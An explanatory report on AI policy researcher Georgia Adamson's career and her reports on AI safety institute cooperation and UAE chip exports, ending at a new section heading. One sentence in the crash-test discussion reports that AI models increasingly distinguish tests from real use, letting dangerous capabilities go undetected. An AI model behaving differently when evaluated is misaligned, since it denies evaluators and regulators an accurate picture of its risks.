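# Georgia Adamson: career and work on AI policy

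## Education, posts and collaborators

Georgia Adamson is an AI policy researcher who works mainly on technological competition between the United States and China and on US export rules for AI chips. She was a research associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, D.C., and then became a Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP). She is now also Senior Policy Advisor at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models. Her reports, nearly all co-written, cover government AI safety institutes (2024), the AI ambitions of the United Arab Emirates (2025), and chip sales to China and other AI exports (2025 and 2026).

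Adamson holds a BA from University College London and an MPhil, a master's degree, from the University of Cambridge, according to IFP's *Georgia Adamson* profile. The profile doesn't give the subjects or years of either degree, or mention any job before CSIS. Her contributor page on the national security law site Lawfare, *Georgia Adamson*, adds her research fields (AI policy, US-China technology competition and US foreign policy) but no dates or earlier jobs. It still places her at CSIS, which lists her as a former research associate, so the Lawfare page is out of date.

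IFP gives no dates for Adamson's job at CSIS either, so they have to be inferred from bylines. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a CSIS briefing on a diplomatic meeting held on 21 and 22 May 2024, already lists her as a research associate. She still had that title in 2025, when the CSIS podcast covered the report on the Emirates. IFP was publishing her work by 25 October 2025, so she moved at some point that year.

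The government appointment is harder to date. IFP's profile uses the name CAISSI, which the center adopted in autumn 2026, so IFP wrote or revised that line then or later. Adamson could have joined months earlier, when the center had its previous name. IFP describes her as "currently serving" at the center but also keeps her title of Technology Fellow and lists a report dated 19 October 2026 under her name. IFP does not specify whether she is on leave, on loan to the government or working both jobs.

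### CSIS and Gregory C. Allen

Adamson worked at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center. The center opened on 3 April 2023 as the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, according to the Wadhwani Foundation's *CSIS Launches Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies* (2023). Its staff study how governments regulate AI, how AI affects the balance of power between countries, and how armed forces and intelligence agencies can use it. This includes research on export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. The center's audience is mostly government officials. According to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page, the team publishes research, testifies to Congress, briefs officials in private, and is in regular contact with the leading AI companies.

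Two publications from 2024 give some idea of what a research associate does there. The briefing on Seoul answers five questions, starting with the first AI summit in Britain and ending with French plans for the next one (French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one topic out of five). Allen and Adamson saw "some merit" in the complaint that the Seoul organizers had diluted the focus on safety by adding other topics. They still thought the meeting was important because three more countries (Japan, South Korea and Canada) had announced safety institutes. In addition, ten countries and the European Union, some of which did not yet have an institute, had signed a statement of intent to make such institutes cooperate.

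The second, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, is a much longer report on how such institutes should work together. The two reviewed public statements by the institutes and relevant officials, and drew on private conversations between CSIS and governments. The work therefore involved document review and policy recommendations, and probably some of the interviewing, though the joint byline doesn't show who did what. Microsoft funded the report, as CSIS states at the end of it. Microsoft had a stake in the subject, since it had joined a consortium attached to the US safety institute and, in October 2024, signed a letter asking Congress to authorize that institute in law. Its position agreed with the report's, but this is not evidence that the money changed any conclusion.

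Gregory C. Allen, the co-author of both pieces, ran the center. He came to CSIS in April 2022 from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director of strategy and policy, according to CSIS (2022). A year later he became founding director of the Wadhwani center, responsible for recruiting its staff. He still had the title in April 2025 (CSIS, *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman*, 2025), so he led the center for most, and perhaps all, of Adamson's time there. Allen was also the founding host of the center's AI Policy Podcast, on which Adamson has appeared first as a colleague and later as an outside guest.

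Allen has since left CSIS. CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta, who had worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI, as director of the center on 4 November 2025, and Allen stayed for a while as senior adviser. On 16 April 2026, Allen announced his departure and introduced Mehta as the new host of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* in the episode *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. Allen now hosts The AI Power Podcast, a weekly show on much the same subjects, and its *Trailer* introduces him as the founder of Decision Tree Research.

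Allen and Adamson worked on the report on the Emirates with Lennart Heim and Sam Winter-Levy. Heim was then an associate information scientist at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Winter-Levy was a fellow for technology and international affairs at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which studies foreign policy. The four discussed the findings in *The UAE's AI Ambitions*, a special episode of the podcast.

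### The Institute for Progress

IFP's *Team* page lists five areas of work: metascience (the incentives and institutions of science), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, and emerging technology. Adamson's reports fall under emerging technology. Within each area, staff choose issues by asking whether success would matter a lot, whether there is an opportunity to make progress now, and whether many other people are already working on the issue.

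Staff at IFP write research reports, give technical help to federal agencies and hold briefings on Capitol Hill. IFP's stated aim is "counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not have happened without its work, and its staff try not to measure success by the number of papers. An IFP paper usually makes a research-backed argument about what officials should do, and two of Adamson's name the decision in their titles, which begin "Should the US Sell". Between 25 October 2025 and 19 October 2026, IFP published five reports that it lists under her name.

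IFP's money comes from foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation. It takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments, so an AI company could not fund a report there, as one did with the 2024 CSIS report. This rule is useful for work on chip exports because chipmakers and their customers stand to gain or lose a lot from the outcome. Foundations have their own aims too, but most of IFP's support is not tied to a particular project, which gives any single funder less influence over what a report recommends.

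Fellows at IFP are mostly full-time staff who write regularly in their own field and deal directly with policymakers in Washington. Three of them are Adamson's co-authors:

- Saif Khan is a Distinguished Technology Fellow and wrote the first of the chip reports with her.
- Tao Burga is a Technology Fellow, the same title as Adamson's.
- Tim Fist directs the institute's work on emerging technology. He has the most technical background on record of the three: ITIF's *Tim Fist* biography, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another policy institute, describes doctoral research at Oxford on the security of AI chips and earlier work at an AI hardware company, Fathom Radiant.

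Adamson's tie to Allen continued after she changed employers. On 5 November 2025, the day after CSIS announced Allen's successor as director, his AI Policy Podcast released *What Selling Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to China Would Mean* (2025), an interview with Khan and Adamson about their first IFP report.

### CAISSI

The center where Adamson now advises is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which she had written about in the 2024 report before she worked there. An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that researches and tests advanced AI models for a government. The Biden administration announced the US institute in November 2023, and it started work in early 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented its plans that July in CSIS's *The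 U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public conversation with Allen.

The Trump administration has changed the name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* recounts. A week later NIST (2025) confirmed to its advisory committee that the center would stay within NIST and be industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The second change, in autumn 2026, put "Super Intelligence" into the title. President Trump prefers this term for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not limit the center to systems smarter than people. NIST still describes the center as industry's main contact for testing and joint research, but now on "commercial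 SI systems".

The full mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, combines technical testing with industrial and foreign policy. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of the national security risks their models could pose, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It helps industry write voluntary standards and develops test methods with other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the spread of foreign systems, and checks adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence on users. The center is also meant to defend American technology abroad against regulation that the US government considers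 burdensome.

That list includes no power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release. The center has a part in the administration's framework for testing the most advanced systems before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), but its own agreements with companies are voluntary. Its work on adversaries' systems and international competition is close to what Adamson wrote about at IFP. She may plausibly work in that area, but IFP gives only her title at the center, not her duties.

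The office is small for such a list. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Two years earlier, Allen and Adamson gave a similar figure as the usual budget of a national safety institute. At that time, CSIS noted, the Biden administration was asking for an extra $47.7 million for the US institute and for related research and standards work. If the Associated Press figure is right, the center has not grown as the administration proposed.

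Its leadership has also changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The replacement resigned after a few months (three, according to a headline in CyberScoop's *CAISI* coverage), and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

On 12 October 2026, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters repeated the report and could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The three officials, whose names have not been disclosed, would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISSI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination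 with the Commerce Department.

In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts differ on how formal the change is but not on its direction, and they seem to come from different people (serving officials in October, former ones in November). It is therefore fairly likely that the White House has more control over the center than it had a year ago.

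Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could prove true, but outsiders will have trouble checking because the center has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. NIST's page for the center still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, under the old name CAISI. Until the center resumes publishing, the public will probably learn little about Adamson's work there, and her views on AI policy are on record mainly in what she published before taking the post.

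## 2024: how AI safety institutes should work together

CSIS published Allen and Adamson's Microsoft-funded report on AI safety institutes on 30 October 2024, three weeks before the network it describes first met. The network's founding document, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), records a "shared ambition" to build a network but sets no timetable and names no leader. The UK government published it on 21 May, and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the network's launch at the Seoul summit. The first members were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya. Kenya joined without having signed the statement, and two signatories, Germany and Italy, did not become separate members.

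### What the institutes had in common

Allen and Adamson define AI safety as a scientific field that evaluates, prevents and mitigates risks from advanced AI systems. They take this definition from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI summit in November 2023. Following the US institute, they apply it only to systems at or beyond the state of the art, though they acknowledge that other people include weaker systems, or questions of ethics and bias. Their narrower definition covers a new model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not a simple hiring program that is biased.

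They then split the field into technical and process-based safety. Technical safety concerns the model: why it behaves as it does (assurance), whether it stays reliable in adverse conditions (robustness), and whether its design produces the intended results (specification). Process-based safety concerns what people do around the model, such as monitoring it and documenting its risks. It includes evaluation, which later became the network's main subject.

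From public statements by the institutes and government officials, Allen and Adamson drew up nine functions that an institute might perform:

1. research on safety tools
2. developing evaluation tools
3. testing AI systems
4. publishing standards and guidelines
5. spreading its research and guidelines to the public
6. forming consortia of outside experts
7. promoting safety guidelines abroad
8. investigating breaches of domestic rules
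9. encouraging domestic innovation

Most members planned to concentrate on the first seven functions, and only the EU's AI Office had a regulatory role. Allen and Adamson treat this overlap as a strong basis for cooperation. That is fair for research and testing but less clear for the seventh function, since institutes that promote different guidelines abroad compete with each other. Many of these functions were still only planned. Most of the institutes were only months old, and Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set one up.

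Annual budgets were mostly around $10 million, though Britain's was about £50 million ($65 million). The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts, and the EU expected to have about 50 in its AI safety unit. The budget figures are rough, and *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG, lists French and Japanese funding as "unclear". Canada's budget was in line with most of the others, according to CFG's figures. Allen and Adamson present it as a possible exception because the government had pledged C$50 million (about US$36 million) over an unspecified period, but CFG reports that the money covers five years, or roughly US$7 million a year.

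Allen and Adamson disagree more seriously with CFG about the EU's AI Office. They count the office as a member with extra duties. CFG argues that it is not really a safety institute, because it has to enforce the EU's AI Act and still had no head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. CFG suggested leaving enforcement with the office and perhaps giving the safety research to a new scientific body.

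### Three reasons for a network

The first reason is that governments had not agreed on what makes a model "frontier" or "secure", or on the steps in a proper test. Allen and Adamson give the example of a company that must show a product is safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions.

If each of the ten governments had its own test of whether a model is secure, a developer would have to run ten tests and prepare ten sets of evidence. With a shared measure, the developer could test once, and each government could compare the result with its own minimum. The governments wouldn't have to agree on how much risk to accept, because one country could require a higher score than another on the same scale, as with cars and aircraft. The developer would still have to meet the highest minimum among the markets it wants to enter.

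The argument for common measures is sensible, but in 2024 the burden was mostly a prediction. Of the members' institutes, only the EU's was a regulator, and it had not yet settled frontier developers' detailed duties. Allen and Adamson also overlook a benefit of duplication. Ten separate tests may catch a fault that one misses, and a flaw in a shared test would mislead all ten governments.

The second reason is economies of scale. Until then the institutes had cooperated in pairs, as the United States and Britain did under a memorandum of April 2024. Linking every pair among ten members would take 45 such agreements. A network could divide the research among its members and avoid paying for the same work several times.

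The third reason is American leadership, an argument plainly aimed at Washington. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, almost all of which are American companies, and the AI Office had to draw up codes of practice for them by 2 May 2025. In the network, US officials would meet the people writing those codes. That gives the United States a good reason to take part, but it gives the other members none and might even make the EU cautious. This argument is also the part of the report closest to Adamson's later work, which is mostly about American interests in AI abroad.

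### Brakes and crash tests

To answer the worry that safety work slows AI down, Allen and Adamson use a comparison common in risk management. Brakes let people drive faster, because nobody would go fast in a car that couldn't stop. They argue that safety work similarly builds trust, which leads to more adoption and innovation. They support this argument with a remark by Elizabeth Kelly, then head of the US institute, but give no data on whether testing has raised trust or adoption anywhere.

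The comparison with car brakes shows that safety and speed can go together, but it describes the industry's incentives less well. A driver who brakes too late is in the crash, while much of the harm from a misused model falls on people who neither built nor bought it. The institutes were also more like vehicle inspectors than brakes, and those outside the EU had no regulatory powers.

The second comparison is with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them with up to five stars. Carmakers advertise good ratings, and Allen and Adamson suggest that AI companies could one day advertise that a model had passed an institute's tests. But NHTSA also sets binding safety standards and can order recalls, so even a poorly rated car has to meet a legal minimum, while most of the institutes had no such minimum for AI models.

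A crash test is useful because a car behaves much the same in the laboratory as on the road. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Testing is still of some use, but a public star rating would be hard to trust until evaluators can deal with this problem.

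### The nine recommendations

On goals, Allen and Adamson advise the network to do a few things well. Members should first agree on a research agenda and then, in the medium term, on a common approach to testing, starting with definitions of terms such as "red teaming" (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). They should publish a statement of the network's mission and scope, and perhaps a list of the risks they will test for. Allen and Adamson propose two deadlines, the San Francisco meeting in November 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025.

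Allen and Adamson recommended that the institutes meet about every six months and hold research exchanges, which require fairly few resources. They wanted members to specialize according to their strengths, with the American, British and Singaporean institutes taking on more at first. They also recommended that the network keep using the AI summits as its main public stage, even though the organizers were shifting their focus from safety to innovation. They thought this shift might even help, since "safety for trust, adoption, and innovation" was an easier sell than "doom and gloom".

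Their proposal for leadership is more contentious. The network worked by consensus or by letting members opt in. Allen and Adamson thought consensus could prevent meaningful action and a rotating leader could be ineffective, so they wanted each member's influence to eventually be proportional to the money, time and expertise it contributed. They expected the American and British institutes to lead under this system, and urged the United States to earn the role by committing resources.

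The rule gives members a reason to invest, but it also favors countries that are already rich. The paper doesn't explain how to weigh money against expertise or access to AI companies. Britain would lead on money alone, since the paper's figures show it spending about six times as much as the United States. CFG also expected Britain to stay ahead.

Allen and Adamson wanted the network to supply technical knowledge to bodies staffed mainly by diplomats. The G7's code of conduct, for example, tells developers to identify and mitigate risks but gives little guidance on how, and the network could provide the tests. They also wanted membership to be open, but suggested that countries might first have to show enough expertise and capacity to contribute. Others could take part through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD. Such a requirement might have excluded Kenya and Australia, which were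 already members, and a country may need access to the network to acquire the expertise that would qualify it to join.

In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy before the same meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed a different solution to the same problem, with three tiers. Countries with established institutes would be core members with full votes, countries whose work was just starting would be associates without votes, and companies, universities and others could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for the United States and Britain, and one to three rotating seats. Weaker countries could therefore join at once and learn by taking part, though with less say. The likely leaders are the same as in the CSIS plan, but a core member's vote would not grow with its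 budget.

Adan and colleagues also address questions that the CSIS recommendations do not. They suggest admitting China as an associate, or individual Chinese institutions as observers, whereas Allen and Adamson do not mention China in their advice on membership. They would let AI companies into some working groups but advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, partly because companies might refuse tests if the results were shared more widely. Their plan is more complete on these points, but it would also require more administration and, eventually, joint funding from a network that had not yet held its first meeting.

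### What the network became

The San Francisco meeting produced several things that Allen and Adamson had called for. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, the members agreed on a mission statement, four priority areas and a research agenda on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), and the United States became the first chair. NIST does not credit the CSIS report with any of this, and some of it was already planned. The report notes that the US government had announced in September that the meeting would settle priorities.

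Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research linked to the agenda. The listed pledges add up to that figure only if South Korea's $1.8 million a year for four years is counted for a single year, so the full commitment was larger. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had also led a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. This put the network ahead of the report's schedule, which left common testing methods for the medium term. The test showed that small differences in method can affect the results, which supports the case for a shared measure but also shows how hard one is to build.

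The Paris summit went worse. Its program included the network in a track called "Trust in AI", according to the Australian Department of Industry. But the US delegation would include no technical staff from the US institute, according to three sources in Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025), and Vice President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Allen and Adamson had foreseen the change of subject, but their hope that it would make the summits a better platform looks too optimistic, at least for Paris.

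The network had no settled chair from then until July 2025, according to slides by South Korea's institute, Korea AISI. The United States also seems to have stopped taking part in the joint tests. It is not among the participants listed for the second test in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), or for the third in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. But US officials attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver.

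The third test was the largest so far and covered agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. One part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In their best languages, the two models behaved safely about 57% and 35% of the time, compared with a top rate of about 99% in an earlier test of conversation. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison is only rough. AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient. In the cybersecurity part, one model became less accurate when testers raised the randomness setting, while the other hardly changed. Two institutes that used different settings could therefore rank the same two models differently, even if neither thought the setting was important.

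In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced that Britain had taken over as coordinator. This fits the idea that the biggest contributors should lead, but the government did not give that reason in its announcement.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the network as frayed and its coordinating role as "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. The lists of participants support the point about testing, but the United States did not leave the network. Its center, by then called CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting at which members confirmed the network's new name. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST promises that the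 center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Allen and Adamson's third reason for a network thus survived a change of administration, though the Trump administration wanted influence without chairing the network.

The network's output since then has been modest and technical. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that members published in February 2026, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. Members left five questions open, including how much evaluators should disclose. The first full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a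 model's full abilities. Members plan to cover agents next.

By then the network had held four main meetings in 20 months, close to the one every six months that Allen and Adamson suggested. The last three took place alongside machine learning conferences, not summits. The network still had the same ten members, so it had not tried the proposed capacity test on a new one. Members also kept making bilateral agreements. The UK government says one of these, between the British institute and a new Australian institute, will allow staff exchanges.

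Four months after the Seoul guidance, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still warned that one model can get different verdicts when jurisdictions use different benchmarks and risk categories, and called for coordinated evaluations with comparable results.

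## 2025: the United Arab Emirates and American AI chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants AI to replace part of its oil income, so it needs AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. For now, only American companies can supply the best ones in large numbers. In 2024 those companies needed a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, to ship them to the UAE. Officials in Washington hesitated mainly because the controls are meant to keep advanced chips from China, the UAE's largest trading partner.

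Guarding the hardware solves only part of the problem, because a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, train a model there and download the result without moving any hardware. The US government therefore has to consider who uses the chips as well as where they are.

The UAE's main AI company is Group 42 (G42), whose chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The Biden administration had held up the investment until G42 promised, among other things, to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China Should Throw Sand* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

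### A research trip with help from the embassy

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (Allen, Adamson and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the United States should support these plans. It came out on 24 January 2025, in the first week of the second Trump administration, but the research dates from October 2024. Allen, Adamson, Heim and Winter-Levy traveled to the UAE with a delegation of American scholars. They interviewed senior Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft in private, toured a data center, and talked to American and allied officials. CSIS set up some meetings through its own contacts and others through the UAE embassy in Washington, which also suggested people to meet. The delegation could refuse these suggestions.

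CSIS discloses at the end of the report that the UAE government paid for some delegation members' travel and lodging. It does not say whether Adamson was one of them. RAND paid for its own staff, and CSIS covered the research and writing from general funds. The UAE government had no input into the text.

A trip like this is a good way to find out what people want and plan, but a much worse way to check whether they are telling the truth. The Emirati government, G42 and Microsoft supplied much of the evidence, and all three wanted more export licenses. For example, the paper concludes that China was pressing the UAE hard to return to Chinese technology. Its main sources for this are an Emirati foreign ministry official and a Microsoft representative, who could both use that pressure to argue for faster approvals. The paper acknowledges the problem in places, and says that its authors could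 not fully verify G42's claims about security.

### The eight assessments

The report makes eight assessments:

1. AI is a real national priority for the UAE, with broad support among its leaders.
2. Emirati officials say they are separating from China in AI, but they want to keep wider economic ties with both powers.
3. China is pressing hard to keep its technological influence in the region.
4. Emirati officials accept the security reasons for US export controls but are frustrated by how Washington applies them.
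5. Microsoft invested in G42 to secure a lead in the cloud infrastructure that runs AI models around the world.
6. G42 wants 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provides.
7. Security at the data center matches normal US commercial practice, which may not be enough as AI advances.
8. The United States has to decide how to deal with "swing states" between it and China, and with the UAE's AI plans in particular.

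The evidence that the UAE is serious about AI is strong because much of it is financial investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024, was expected to reach $100 billion in assets and was one of the first four equity funders of OpenAI's Stargate data center project.

Officials were frustrated by how US export controls classified the UAE. BIS had placed it in country group D:4, which covers missile technology concerns and also included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. One official objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". Another said the government was reluctant to break further with China until Washington explained how the UAE could move to a less restricted group. A G42 executive was more accommodating and supported giving Americans exclusive access to each new generation of chips for a period, such as six months, before exports began.

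### Had G42 really broken with China?

As evidence, a G42 representative told the authors that the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. G42 also said that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, some of it from Huawei. Microsoft officials said that their staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers removing Huawei equipment. This is fairly good evidence that equipment was removed, although Microsoft was not a neutral witness. The dollar figure is less impressive, since a G42 representative admitted that a sizable part of the hardware had already lost much of its value.

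The sale of the investments is more doubtful. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. Allen and colleagues call this "more of a reorganization than true divestment". They add that Lunate advertises an exchange-traded fund whose top holdings include Alibaba and Xiaomi. The fund is weak evidence, because holding it gives an investor no access to a Chinese company's technology.

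The hardware and the investments also raise different worries. Huawei equipment in a data center could give China access to it, and removing the equipment removes that risk no matter who owns the shares. The shares matter more as a sign of where Emirati leaders expect to do business.

Other Emirati companies may be a bigger problem than Lunate. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 that covered its data centers, and a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon eight months later. While still working with Huawei, e& also owned 40 percent of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centers in the UAE. G42 owned the rest.

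The authors also find it odd that China had not complained publicly about the loss of its hardware, since it has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. They think the silence could suggest a quiet agreement. It could just as well mean that China did not want to quarrel with a friendly country over one company's old servers.

### Microsoft's plans and the advice to Washington

G42 and Khazna were building three data centers for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. Allen and colleagues say the three together are equivalent to nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though their figures for the separate sites add up to 80,000 to 90,000. The centers would run trained AI models for customers, a business Microsoft expected to grow very fast.

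The UAE attracted Microsoft partly because it had electricity to spare, while American companies were struggling to get enough at home. Emirati law also requires some sensitive data to stay in the country, so local data centers would have ready customers. G42 could help Microsoft enter other markets too, beginning with Kenya, where the two companies planned an initial investment of $1 billion.

The report has weaker evidence for its claim that Khazna could build for about a quarter of the global average cost. The claim is apparently based on a reported price of $272 million for the 100-megawatt center. But Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt for a group of new centers, about the same as the American average of $10 million to $11 million.

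The main strategic argument from Microsoft's executives was that once the UAE had built its systems on American infrastructure, switching to Huawei would soon be too difficult. The paper questioned this, because a rich AI company can afford to work across several platforms, as Anthropic does. G42 was already using chips from the American company Cerebras, had made a deal with Qualcomm, and wanted its services to work on any supplier's chips. Emirati officials also said that they had chosen the United States because they thought its technology was better, so they might change their minds if China caught up. This weakens the case for exports, since chips give the United States less lasting influence if the UAE can switch suppliers.

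Adamson and her co-authors toured a 21-megawatt data center and found its security plausible and in line with industry practice. But they worried that commercial standards mostly deal with privacy and ordinary crime, while a state trying to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a much stronger opponent. American data centers weren't ready for such an opponent either. Adamson and her co-authors also wanted close checks on customers and their use of the chips, because of the risk of remote access.

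They concluded that the United States could support the Microsoft projects but should be careful about endorsing the UAE's wider ambitions. G42 executives talked of building about 5 gigawatts of data centers inside the UAE, perhaps with other partners, which was roughly 30 times what they were building for Microsoft. The UAE was also developing its own models. Local professionals told them the models were poor, but more American chips and talent might turn the models into real competitors. They advised officials to ask what the UAE was doing about companies other than G42 and to spell out any extra security they wanted.

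This is sensible advice, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is how many chips would be too many and what should make Washington stop. By May 2025 the two governments were discussing 500,000 chips a year.

### Adamson's own statements, March to May 2025

Allen and Adamson discussed the report with their co-authors in a 53-minute podcast episode on 4 March. They spent about 18 minutes on relations between the UAE and China, twice as long as on either the Microsoft deal or the future of export controls. The published outline does not attribute any view to Adamson alone.

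Adamson stated her own position more clearly in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, which Lawfare published on 13 April (Adamson, 2025). Three weeks earlier, the White House had announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, issued in January, was due to take effect in mid-May and would have capped chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. Adamson expected the UAE to use its investment pledge to get the rule withdrawn or to get better terms under it, and she urged the Trump administration to be wary of this "courtship".

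Adamson had new evidence from February, when 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies. Representatives of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, a minority shareholder in G42, also went. The visit supports her claim that the UAE would not deal exclusively with the United States, though it doesn't show that anyone offered China access to American chips.

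Adamson reads too much into a remark by an Emirati minister, who had said that countries able to navigate between the two powers get the most out of their opportunities. She writes that it suggests officials were considering a future in which the UAE sides with China, which the minister did not say. The January report quotes the same remark as a sign of careful balancing.

She wanted every shipment to come with strict conditions, such as regular reporting, staff vetting and customer checks, and BIS to have enough money to enforce them. She did not call for a ban. She suggested that if the administration kept the diffusion rule, it could publish the security requirements the UAE would have to meet for a better classification. She also warned against bartering chips for "short-term favors".

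The administration dropped the diffusion rule in May, just before President Trump visited the Gulf and announced a deal. Under the deal, G42 would build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE could import about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, interviewed Adamson later that month. She described the controls she had seen on her visit as "robust" in many ways, a more favorable description than any in the January report. But she said the United States would not get exported chips back "anytime soon", and that it was still "a bit hazy" how the Commerce Department would enforce the new deal's security pledges. She also raised a concern unrelated to China, noting that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not democracies and have a history of surveillance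 and human rights abuses.

Her position hardened somewhat between January and April. The joint report had balanced its warnings with support for Microsoft's projects, but her article did not endorse them. In May her tone softened, perhaps because the deal had been announced and the remaining question was how to carry it out. The policy she supported hardly changed. She accepted exports throughout, as long as the government imposed strict conditions and could check that they were met.

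### The case for the deals

Supporters had some good arguments. American companies, which the US government can regulate directly, would operate about four-fifths of the computing capacity. Those companies were also short of power and building permits at home. The Trump administration argued that blanket restrictions could push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters story on KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, whom The Cipher Brief interviewed alongside Adamson, worried about remote access but agreed that the United States could not withhold its technology from the rest of the world.

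But China was not yet much of an alternative. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* compares the UAE's 500,000 chips a year with the 3,000 less advanced chips in Huawei's first planned deployment of AI chips abroad, in Malaysia. So the United States was under little pressure to hurry and was in a strong position to ask for something in return.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* makes the best case for the deals on this basis. It proposes that the United States make access to chips conditional on limiting Gulf investment in Chinese AI and replacing Chinese cloud services, such as the Tencent system behind the UAE government's online platform. Gulf money could also help build American cloud services in poorer countries. The proposal is close to Adamson's view that chips are a source of leverage, but more optimistic about what the United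 States could get for them. It depends just as much on the government following through.

### From slow approvals to license-free chips

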